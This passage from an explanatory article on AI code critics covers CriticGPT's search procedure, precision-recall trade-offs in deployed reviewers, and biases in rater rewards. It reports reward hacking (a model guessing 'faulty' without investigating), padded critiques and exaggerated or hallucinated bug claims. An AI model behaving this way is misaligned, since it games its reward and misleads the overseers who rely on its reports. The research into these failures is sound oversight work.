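FSBS lets a developer change the balance after training. CriticGPT puts a formatting mark before each passage it quotes from the answer. The researchers call each quoted passage a highlight. If a program adds that opening mark to a critique, the critic has to quote another passage and find something to say about it. The search uses this trick repeatedly:

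1. Begin a critique with the opening mark and let the critic complete it in four different ways.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Reopen both critiques by deleting the marker that ends the text. If the last paragraph has no highlight, delete that too, since it is often just a closing remark that the code needs fixing. Then add the opening mark again.
4. Let the critic continue each of the two critiques in four ways, score the eight results and keep the best two.
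5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been four rounds in all, counting the first.

The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, so the total is:

4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

The search then considers all 28, including the shorter ones from early rounds, and picks the critique with the highest value of:

reward score + modifier × number of highlights

The modifier is the bonus for each highlight. It is used only in this final choice, so a developer can try a different balance on the same 28 critiques without running the critic again.

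For example, suppose the answer with the broken list function also contains a second function, which is meant to reverse a list but returns `input_list[:-1:]`. That expression drops the last item and leaves the others in their original order. Here are three candidates from the search, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Highlights | Reward score | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
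|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: the shared list | 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Medium: adds the failed reversal and the name `n_lists` | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Long: adds a false claim about a crash and a complaint about missing comments | 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The short critique wins when the modifier is below 0.2, the medium one when it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the long one when it is above 0.4.

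The medium critique is better than the short one because it reports a second real bug and adds only one nitpick. The long critique adds a false claim and another nitpick but reports no further bugs. The bonus is the same for every highlight, true or false, so the search relies on the reward model to penalize the bad ones.

The modifier also overrides the raters' own balance between missed errors and false alarms. With a modifier of 0.3, the medium critique is chosen even though its reward score is 0.4 lower than the short critique's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means raters would prefer the short critique about 60% of the time.

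### The curve on natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, set so that the chosen critiques matched the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among all the critiques in the search. CriticGPT's critiques at these settings averaged two, three, four and five highlights, respectively. On natural bugs, the settings that produced more comprehensive critiques also produced more nitpicks and hallucinated problems.

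McAleese and colleagues used the setting with four highlights for most of their results, where CriticGPT was more comprehensive than ChatGPT and made fewer spurious complaints, so its advantage didn't come from length alone. Human critiques were less comprehensive than CriticGPT's but contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than either model's. The researchers admit that CriticGPT's rate of such complaints was "still quite high".

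The researchers also ran the search with ChatGPT writing the critiques and the same reward model scoring them. ChatGPT had no special training as a critic and wrote longer critiques, so they averaged four, five, six and seven highlights in the four settings. The search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting reached high precision.

A search can only choose from the critiques a model writes, and ChatGPT apparently wrote few that were both short and accurate. Reinforcement learning had made such critiques common in CriticGPT's output.

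Nobody knows which point on the curve is best for CriticGPT's original purpose, helping people rate ChatGPT's answers. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings with the critic at each setting, train a ChatGPT model on each set of ratings and compare the models. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive.

### The trade-off in newer models

Stronger models still face this trade-off. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 174 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The model reviewed the changes in a single pass, and then again with a procedure that told it to look for bugs it had missed. The share of known bugs it caught rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the share of its comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant rose from 16% to 34%.

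More comments can't explain this result, because the published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.2 made fewer with the second procedure, about 6.4 per change compared with 7.6 in the single pass. Over the whole set, it caught ten more bugs but made about 160 more useless comments and fewer other valid suggestions. Pressure to find more bugs can therefore make a critic less accurate even when it makes fewer comments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged which comments were useful, so it may have counted some plausible false claims as useful.

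*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a similar spread on a benchmark with 1,505 reference comments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 23–29% recall but only 7–8% precision when it ran on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max. With the newer Claude 4.8 Opus, recall fell to 13% and precision rose to 16%.

The paper's system had 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall. The paper attributes these results to a separate module that tries to disprove each comment and removes only those that the changed code directly contradicts. This should miss fewer real bugs than asking for a shorter review, because the module keeps comments whose evidence is elsewhere in the project. All of these precision figures may be too low, since a correct comment can count as a false alarm if nobody had put it on the reference list.

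### What a comment is worth

OpenAI had to choose a balance when it deployed a code reviewer as part of Codex, its coding agent, in 2025. Trębacz and colleagues explain that they want comments that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

FSBS, which Trębacz designed for CriticGPT, gives every highlight the same bonus. Here, a comment's value depends on how likely it is to be right and how much trouble it would prevent.

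Suppose a comment, if correct, would save a developer 60 minutes of later work. It takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is:

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%, so the reviewer should report some bugs that it thinks are probably not there.

Now suppose the comment would save only 4 minutes. Its value is:

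4p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 15

A nitpick is a comment that takes longer to check than it saves, so the developer loses a minute even if the comment is right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. This definition is more exact than the one CriticGPT's raters had, and it also explains why people disagree about nitpicks. A better name than `n_lists` might save one reader half an hour of confusion and another reader nothing.

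In general, a comment is worth making when p is above:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

With invented costs in minutes, the threshold varies widely:

| Saved if correct | Checking | False alarm | Worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 | above 21% |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | never |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | above 57% |
| 60 | 5 | 60 | above 54% |
| 2,400 (a working week) | 5 | 10 | above 0.6% |

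A possible bug that could waste a week of work is worth mentioning even if it is very unlikely. A comment that takes half an hour to check is worth making only if it is much more likely to be right, so a reviewer can also make comments more valuable by making them easier to verify.

The formula works only if the reviewer's confidence is accurate. If the reviewer is 50% confident in comments that are right 10% of the time, it will report them even though they fall well short of the 21% threshold. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving the reviewer more computation mostly improved its calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy) and reduced false alarms.

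### Why OpenAI preferred precision

Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, mainly because developers bypass a slow or noisy tool and then miss the errors it would have caught.

A false alarm wastes developers' time and also makes them less likely to read the next comment. In the table, counting a false alarm as 60 lost minutes instead of 10 raises the threshold from 21% to 54%. Trębacz and colleagues call their choice of balance an "opinionated guess" and don't publish values for any of the losses involved.

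Developers can change the balance with written instructions instead of a numerical modifier like the one in FSBS. OpenAI tested instructions that ranged from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible. Asking for more findings raised recall but lowered precision. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5. A team can also put its own instructions in a file in the code repository and use different ones for different parts of the project. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz explained that parts of a codebase carry different risks and need different levels of scrutiny.

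OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks that help train its models to write code. No developer has to read these complaints, so checking them takes very little effort, and missing a mistake is worse than raising a false alarm. In the first example, the threshold drops from 21% to about 3% if checking takes no time and a false alarm is as bad as losing 2 minutes.

The training checks can also use extra information about each task, so the code's purpose is clear. A deployed reviewer often has only an incomplete description, and what looks like a bug may be deliberate.

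Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker could fail both at training a model to write code and at reviewing code. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. They therefore train code review as a separate task, although the same underlying model both writes and reviews code.

CriticGPT's critiques were meant for people who rate ChatGPT's answers. These raters have to check its claims, as developers do with a deployed reviewer. But raters are paid to look for mistakes, so they may tolerate more false alarms than a developer who wants to finish a change.

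### How developers respond

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company, as well as all of OpenAI's own. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions people left on comments were positive.

Both numbers suggest that the comments were usually worth reading, but neither measures precision. People can ignore a comment without leaving a reaction. Codex often helps make the requested change, so accepting a doubtful comment takes little effort.

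The reviewer also checks code written by its own model. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. However, in their test on known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, possibly because a model has trouble recognising the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

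Field signals like these are also weak evidence of recall, because a missed bug produces no comment for anyone to accept or reject. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but they give no figure. Missed bugs may also do more harm if people rely on the reviewer, and Trębacz has seen developers treat its approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends using Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review.

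Independent data confirms that the Codex reviewer makes few comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied public pull requests written by AI agents. Codex averaged about 0.9 comments per pull request, compared with 1.5 to 2.4 for GitHub's Copilot and 4.9 to 8.1 for Amazon Q, depending on which product had written the code.

GitHub has also moved towards precision. Its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that the company first aimed for thoroughness, then learned that developers preferred fewer, more important comments. Copilot now makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, but it still averages 5.1 comments per review. That average is higher than in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, which covers only AI-written code and includes earlier versions of the reviewer.

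The measured rate at which developers accept comments depends heavily on how researchers count acceptance. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex from 341 popular Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that they had fixed the problem, and 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) met this standard. It is looser than OpenAI's standard because someone can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code.

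The study also gives some idea of why comments fail. Developers replied to only about 7% of the unresolved comments, most often to say that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was deliberately written that way. They were less likely to act on long and complex comments, and more likely to act on comments that included a specific code change.

Other results are much less favourable. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, cite earlier research in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from various automated reviewers. Their own study covered 98 abandoned pull requests reviewed only by automated tools. For 12 of the 13 tools, fewer than 60% of comments, on average, raised a significant issue such as a crash, a security flaw or a performance problem. The researchers identified these issues partly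 by searching for keywords, and they left out merged pull requests, where the comments may have been better.

OpenAI's more recent work tries to improve recall by giving the reviewer information it can't get from the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a change that renames an internal notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The new code compiles and looks like harmless tidying, but other programs that listen for the old name would stop receiving the notification. Developers can warn the reviewer about this with a short rule in the repository.

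In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems with such rules and 58.3% without them. OpenAI built the test around violations of those rules, so the gain doesn't show that the reviewer finds more bugs of other kinds. Srikanth also found that broad rules easily led to unnecessary comments, while narrow rules that described an acceptable alternative worked better. OpenAI included harmless changes in its tests to see whether the reviewer would flag them, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the 98%.

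## What the reward favours besides catching planted errors

Suppose a critic were rewarded only for critique-bug inclusion, which means pointing out the planted bug. In the earlier example, where 20% of comments describe the bug and 10% are false, a critique with 20 comments catches the bug 99% of the time and contains at least one false claim 88% of the time. Training would keep pushing towards longer lists, because extra comments raise the chance of catching the bug, while other complaints, even false ones, don't lower the reward.

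Such a reward also gives the same score to every critique that catches the bug. Critiques A, B and D of the list function all point out the shared list, so they would tie, even though B adds a false claim and D a trivial one. The rater's overall ranking (A, D, B, C) separates them. CriticGPT's reward model learns from such rankings, so it can learn to reward true claims, short comments and reports of serious problems that nobody planted, as well as anything else that sways the raters.

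*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether programs were faulty. In the training set, 85% of the programs were faulty. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, apparently because it had learned to guess that programs were faulty instead of investigating them. A critic rewarded only for catching planted bugs would have to name the right bug, but it could also earn reward without investigating, by listing the most common kinds of bug every time.

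### False claims and nitpicks

The overall ranking lets raters penalize false and trivial complaints. On natural bugs, CriticGPT made fewer such complaints than ChatGPT but far more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues found the same order on planted bugs. People made fewer such complaints partly because they made fewer comments overall.

These rates count only the false claims that raters recognised, and some are hard to recognise. In one published example, a person had written two Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a message. CriticGPT made two specific complaints:

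- The code imports the library `pycryptodome` under the name `Crypto` instead of its preferred name, `Cryptodome`, and so risks a clash with an older, insecure library.
- The encryption function discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering.

McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this code is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The complaint about the tag is correct, because the decryption function never checks one. The complaint about the name is doubtful, because `pycryptodome` normally installs as `Crypto`, while a companion package installs as `Cryptodome`. Both complaints would look equally expert to a rater who had never used the library.

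A rater who believes the complaint about the name will probably rank the critique higher for it, and the reward model then learns to score similar complaints as if they identified real errors. The description of the planted bug doesn't help the rater check the complaint, because it covers only that bug. A second opinion from someone who knows the library would help.

### Problems that nobody planted

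Overall rankings should also reward a critic for finding serious flaws that nobody knew about in advance, which a reward based on a list of known errors would miss. Peer review suggests that such flaws are common. When Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of the same scientific papers, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review. Scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that human reviewers had also made. They were somewhat less likely to rate the new ones as highly significant (58% compared with 64%).

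CriticGPT learned to report unplanted problems less reliably than planted ones. Without search, it was generally more cautious than ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to omit many types of error that were less common among planted bugs. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones.

They don't list these types, but the way people plant bugs suggests a few. A person who edits working code can easily reverse a comparison or repeat a single list `n` times. A misunderstanding that runs through a whole program is harder to plant, because no small edit to a correct program would produce it. For example, a user might ask for the median income per household and get an answer that calculates it per person throughout.

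The ranking process probably makes the problem worse. Raters can see at once that a comment about the planted bug is right, but they have to investigate comments about other flaws, and may give up or wrongly reject them. Correct comments about unplanted flaws are therefore rewarded less reliably, and a critic can raise its average score by leaving out the doubtful ones.

A second experiment in *Beyond the Verdict* made the model more cautious by subtracting 0.5 from its reward each time it accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 77% to 63%. This model could avoid penalties by accepting fewer programs, whereas a cautious CriticGPT can avoid them by making fewer complaints.

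CriticGPT's search procedure recovered some of the loss. It improved performance on both planted and natural bugs, using the same reward model that had guided the critic's training. The reward model must therefore have given reasonable scores to many comments that CriticGPT had learned to leave out, although the search's bonus for extra comments also helped.

### Severity and exaggeration

Other things being equal, a critique that points out a security hole should rank above one that points out a misspelt label. But raters often have only the critique's description to judge how serious a problem is.

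CriticGPT's critique of the `/safedir` function shows how this can go wrong. Besides the real security flaw and the exaggerated warning about read-only files, the critique included complaints that printing error messages could expose internal workings or data, and that catching every kind of error in one place, without handling it securely, could lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". It ended with the statement that all of these issues "must be addressed".

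A critique can score better by making a minor complaint sound dangerous, because raters may then not count it as a nitpick and may also find the critique more comprehensive. The description of the known bug is little help to raters here, since it doesn't cover how serious the other complaints are. An experienced programmer would recognise many of the exaggerations, but this takes time and relevant knowledge.

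Newer models find important problems, but they also exaggerate. In a study by Kim and colleagues, scientists rated the significance of correct criticisms on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.2's averaged 1.61, compared with 1.39 for each paper's best-rated human reviewer. However, only 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of those human reviewers'. Three weaknesses accounted for most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms, and one of them was inflating minor issues.

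The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them focus on important ones. They were general-purpose models prompted to write reviews, so their exaggeration can't be blamed on a reward like CriticGPT's, although such a reward could make it worse.

### What padding does to a rating

Length is the best-documented quality that people reward by mistake. Longer critiques often contain more useful points, so a correlation between length and ratings is weak evidence that people reward length itself. Goldberg and colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which they lengthened reviews without improving them.

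Researchers chose one review of each of ten papers and wrote a padded version by hand. They restated headings in the opening sentences of sections, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out multiple-choice answers in words, and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The 458 evaluators had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference and knew the relevant field, but had not seen the original reviews. Each received one of the papers with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random. The researchers didn't tell them that the experiment was about length.

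The average overall score rose from 3.73 to 4.29 on the seven-point scale. Scores for all four narrower qualities rose too:

| Quality | Scale | Increase from padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructive feedback | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Support for its evaluations | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 59% |
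| Understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 57% |

The last column compares the scores of two randomly chosen evaluators of the same review, one for each version, and counts ties as half. If padding had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Even people who had overseen other reviewers at the conference scored the padded reviews 0.39 points higher on average.

Coverage rose most, by about a fifth of the scale's full range, compared with a tenth for the overall score. Coverage is the closest match to comprehensiveness on CriticGPT's form. Padding helps because an evaluator who finds several sentences under every heading may not notice that they repeat each other.

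A 64% chance of a higher score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, slightly more than CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers on natural bugs. Worthless text can therefore produce a difference as large as the ones researchers report as progress. This doesn't mean that CriticGPT won by padding, because its raters saw four critiques side by side, which makes repetition easier to spot, and had instructions to favour concise ones.

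The experiment used only ten reviews, and the evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences for anyone. They might have read more carefully if an award had depended on their scores.

Evidence about length in ratings of model-written critiques is less direct. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for critics that can handle images as well as text, used a language model as its judge and gave it a reference critique with a score fixed at 8. The judge tended to score longer critiques higher. These critiques often explained their reasoning more fully, so they may have partly deserved their higher scores.

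A reward model can also learn a preference for length from how a dataset was built. Cooper and colleagues warn about this in their collection of philosophical critiques. The long critiques they wrote were almost always strong, and the model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could do well on the dataset by recognising length and writing style without following the arguments. CriticGPT's reward model may have learned a preference for short critiques, because its gold critiques were short and overrated.

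### How far length can be corrected

A planted bug limits how much a critique can gain from padding. A rater can see when a long critique missed the bug, and will usually rank it below a short one that caught it. Peer review offers some support. In earlier research cited by Goldberg and colleagues, reviewers read an invented medical paper with known flaws, and editors tended to rate reviews more highly if they reported more of the flaws, although the relationship was only moderate. But when two critiques both catch the bug, padding can still decide which one the rater prefers.

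Telling raters to favour concise critiques helps with this second case. CriticGPT, trained on rankings made under such instructions, wrote fewer comments than ChatGPT. But the instructions work only if raters recognise padding, and the evaluators at NeurIPS apparently often didn't.

Another option is to count a critique's separate points instead of its words. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) do this for conference reviews in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*. GPT-5.2 rewrites each review as a list of distinct points, grouping sentences about the same issue, and a program then counts the points. A summary repeated in three sections should therefore count once. The method doesn't correct for triviality, since ten nitpicks still count as ten points.

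Correcting for length can also cause new problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers remove one bias from a reward model, training shifts towards the flawed signals that remain. It cites work on chatbot answers in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices. On questions where people wanted a longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled.

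A critic could have the same problem. A program with five serious bugs needs a longer critique than a program with one, so a fixed penalty for length would discourage some of the most useful critiques. And if extra comments no longer raised the reward, training could instead make each comment sound more alarming.

### Confident claims that are wrong

People also tend to trust text that sounds confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers and experts reported in model answers written in more and less assertive styles. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. If the same holds for critiques, raters will often prefer a confident false claim to a cautious true one.

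CriticGPT's published comments are mostly assertive. It ends its doubtful complaint about `pycryptodome` with "This should be avoided", and in its correct complaint about the authentication tag it calls the omission "dangerous". A reader can't tell from the tone which complaint to believe. When raters reward this tone, their comparisons don't train the reward model to favour critiques that admit uncertainty.

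*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often people accept bad advice from an AI assistant. In the final trial, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and participants ended up agreeing with it 29% of the time. Conversations with the assistant persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for fixed hints. A written critique is more like a fixed hint because the rater can't argue with it, so 17% is probably the better guide to how often raters would accept a wrong critique.

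The experiments also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. Participants who received feedback and could talk with the assistant found a previously helpful assistant more convincing than an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. Raters of critiques often work without feedback too, because nobody tells them whether an obscure complaint was true unless a colleague checks the task. Experience alone therefore won't teach them which kinds of complaint to doubt.

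Raters can reliably check whether a critique identifies the reference bug by comparing its comment with the bug's description. This lets them reject a confident explanation of the wrong bug, but they must rely on their own knowledge to judge every other claim in the critique.

Experts can do better when they have time to examine the reasoning. In Cooper and colleagues' example about Aunt Dahlia, the mistaken critique looked for a hidden "ought" in the premise that reports her belief. Another critique opened with the same sentence but found the "ought" in the other premise, that all her beliefs are true. If Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that premise implies that he ought to. All three experts gave this critique full marks for strength and the mistaken one almost none. Both critiques sound equally confident, so the experts must have followed the logic.

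### Raters with a personal stake

Goldberg and colleagues found an even larger bias when authors rated reviews of their own papers. They matched 418 pairs of ratings, each pair from one author who had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had given them similar quality scores.

The favourable review had an 82% chance of getting the higher score from the author, with ties counted as half. It scored 1.41 points higher on average, about two and a half times the effect of padding. The other groups of evaluators showed no strong preference for favourable reviews. The authors had nothing to gain from their ratings, so the preference may have been sincere.

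CriticGPT's raters had a personal stake in the bug they had planted and the critique they had written about it, and they tended to overrate that critique. They had no such stake in the original code, which ChatGPT had written. Bias towards one's own code is a bigger concern for systems that learn from developers' reactions to comments on their work, as Meta's code reviewer did. A developer who dislikes criticism, or who simply wants to finish a change, may reject a correct comment.

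Asking more detailed questions doesn't solve this problem. NeurIPS authors also gave unfavourable reviews lower scores on all four narrower qualities, by 0.97 to 1.28 points on the five-point scale. Instructions about length don't help either, since the reviews in each pair were already similar in length. The best remedy is to have someone else do the rating, as in CriticGPT's final evaluations.

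### Critiques that people like and critiques that help

Even an unbiased reader may prefer a critique that turns out to be less useful. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* tested this by asking people to judge both critiques and the revised answers they led to.

The paper's method, called RCO, trains a critic without asking which critique looks better. A model revises the original answer five times with the help of each critique, and another model compares every revision with the original. The critique's reward is:

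reward = (revisions preferred + ½ × ties) / total comparisons

For the list function, critique A would probably score well, because a revision based on it should build a new list each time. Critique C would lead to a better name and an extra comment, but the function would still be broken.

The researchers applied RCO to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared the resulting critic with three others: the same model without this training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also without this training, and the eight-billion-parameter model trained instead on a language model's preferences between critiques. Three PhD students compared critiques of 200 answers, split equally among dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. They also compared revisions that a smaller model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, had written using these critiques.

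The table shows how often people preferred RCO's version minus how often they preferred the other critic's, in percentage points:

| RCO compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, untrained | 31 | 22.5 |
| Same model, trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Larger model, untrained | 50.5 | 19.5 |

People liked the preference-trained critic's critiques almost as much as RCO's, but liked the larger model's much less. Yet RCO's lead on revisions was about the same in every comparison, so the preference-trained critic's more popular critiques didn't produce better revisions than the larger model's. With 200 answers, each lead has a standard error of roughly six points, which is too small to explain the large differences in the middle column.

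The results also varied by task. On question answering, people preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained model's by 20 points but preferred the untrained model's revisions by five points. Each task had only 40 answers, so this reversal could be due to chance.

The students also chose accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructive suggestions as the main reason for each preference. RCO's critiques did well on accuracy, clarity and practical suggestions. Critiques from the preference-trained critic were often richer and more thorough, but their suggestions were vaguer, and some were wrong. One wrongly described koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, as containing pickled vegetables. Another criticised a news article instead of the summary. A third called for citations to academic studies, and the model that revised the answer then made things up.

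Thoroughness therefore seems to be one of the qualities that make a critique likeable but not necessarily useful. Detailed analysis impresses readers, but a model revising the answer needs instructions on what to change.

The results were similar on a larger test set, where GPT-4 compared the revised answers with the originals. The untrained eight-billion-parameter critic scored 75.8 out of 100, the preference-trained version 72.9 and the RCO-trained version 84.3. Preference training raised the scores of three of the other four models in the study, but always by less than RCO did.

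These results don't show exactly what would happen with human rankings, because the preference-trained critic learned from a language model's choices. The model that wrote the revisions was also weak, even for its time, and may have failed to use some good critiques. CriticGPT also has a different purpose, since a person who only needs to judge an answer can benefit from a critique that explains a bug well but doesn't suggest a fix. Rewarding the revisions is more direct for a tool meant to improve answers.

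### Checking what the reward has taught

The separate questions on CriticGPT's form can expose some of these unwanted preferences. If a critic's overall rating rises while its catch rate stays the same and its concision score falls, padding is a likely cause of the higher rating.

Cooper and colleagues measure padding more directly, by having raters score each critique for "dead weight", meaning how much of it is unrelated to criticising the argument. The restated headings and copied abstracts from the NeurIPS experiment would count as dead weight. CriticGPT's form has only the question about concision, which doesn't distinguish a long critique full of useful points from one full of filler.

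But scoring each quality separately doesn't guarantee that the scores are independent. Padding raised every score at NeurIPS, including the one for understanding the paper. Yang and colleagues point to earlier research on this halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the scores for individual qualities. Goldberg and colleagues also found that a single rule could predict evaluators' overall scores from the four narrower ones with an average error of only about 0.45 points. Evaluators may have based the overall score on the narrower ones, or formed a general impression first and chosen the narrower scores to match.

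The question about the reference bug is the least exposed to halo effects because raters can check their answer against a written description. Developers could create similar reference points for the other qualities by planting flaws in critiques as well as in code. For example, they could add a false but plausible claim to a sound critique, or pad it with repetition, and see whether raters rank the altered version lower. This would show directly which flaws raters can detect, and therefore which ones the reward model could learn to penalize. The CriticGPT paper reports no such test.

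## Whether preferred critiques help people judge answers

People can prefer a critique that doesn't improve anyone's judgement of the answer, for instance one that describes a flaw they would have noticed anyway. Testing whether critics help requires experiments that compare people who have a critic with people who don't.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran such an experiment with their 2022 critic. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a long text and wrote as many critiques of it as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score, which they could copy and edit. Each question had three summaries: one by a model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw.

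Raters with help found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Being more critical doesn't prove that they judged better, because people who see several complaints may accept false ones.

The misleading summaries provide a check, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The summary writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without. Raters wrote more critiques when they had help, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from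 about 0.23 to 0.39.

This is good evidence that critiques help people notice flaws, although raters who saw critiques still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, where raters usually choose between answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried an experiment with comparisons but found it harder to work with. Their critic had learned by imitation, so the result also can't show whether training a critic on people's rankings of critiques makes it more helpful.

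### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

Before a rater reviewed a piece of code, McAleese and colleagues filled in the review with CriticGPT's critique. The rater could then keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Raters often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own.

Teams of people working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than CriticGPT's own, and about as comprehensive. No setting of CriticGPT's search matched this combination. The teams' critiques were also much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, though they contained more nitpicks and hallucinated problems. On natural bugs, other raters preferred the teams' critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, with a 69% confidence interval of 58.0–62.8%.

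However, CriticGPT alone had beaten unassisted people by about the same margin (62.8%). Deleting false claims made the critiques more accurate, but apparently didn't make judges like them more. The judges may have cared little about those claims, or the reviewers may have also deleted some good comments.

The experiment also measured only how good the written critiques were. McAleese and colleagues don't report whether reviewers with a draft critique would have rated the code itself more accurately.

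### How a draft steers the reviewer

Starting from a draft can also narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted problems such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs. Developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a draft by GPT-4, which had no special training as a critic. In a third condition, they started from a draft that described every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this draft but told developers it was generated automatically.

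Developers reported an average of 11.8 problems when they started from GPT-4's draft and 7.7 when they started from scratch. But the median review caught half of the planted problems either way. GPT-4's drafts had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added few that the drafts had missed. The extra problems were mostly minor.

Developers who started from GPT-4's draft reviews concentrated on the lines the drafts mentioned. Across 24 reviews in each condition, they commented on 371 different lines with a draft and 484 without one. The drafts didn't save time, because developers had to read and check the comments.

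Developers usually reported all of the planted problems when they had the complete draft, so a better critic should help more. Critics have improved a lot since GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed in open-source projects. The best model caught 71.9% of them within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. But the complete draft in the developer experiment listed only real problems, so it didn't test whether people can reject the false claims that a real critic still makes.

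Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has written their own. This would also keep raters' judgements more independent. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people using the same AI critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that sharing a critique makes raters agree more, but if it does, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

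### Answers already rated "flawless"

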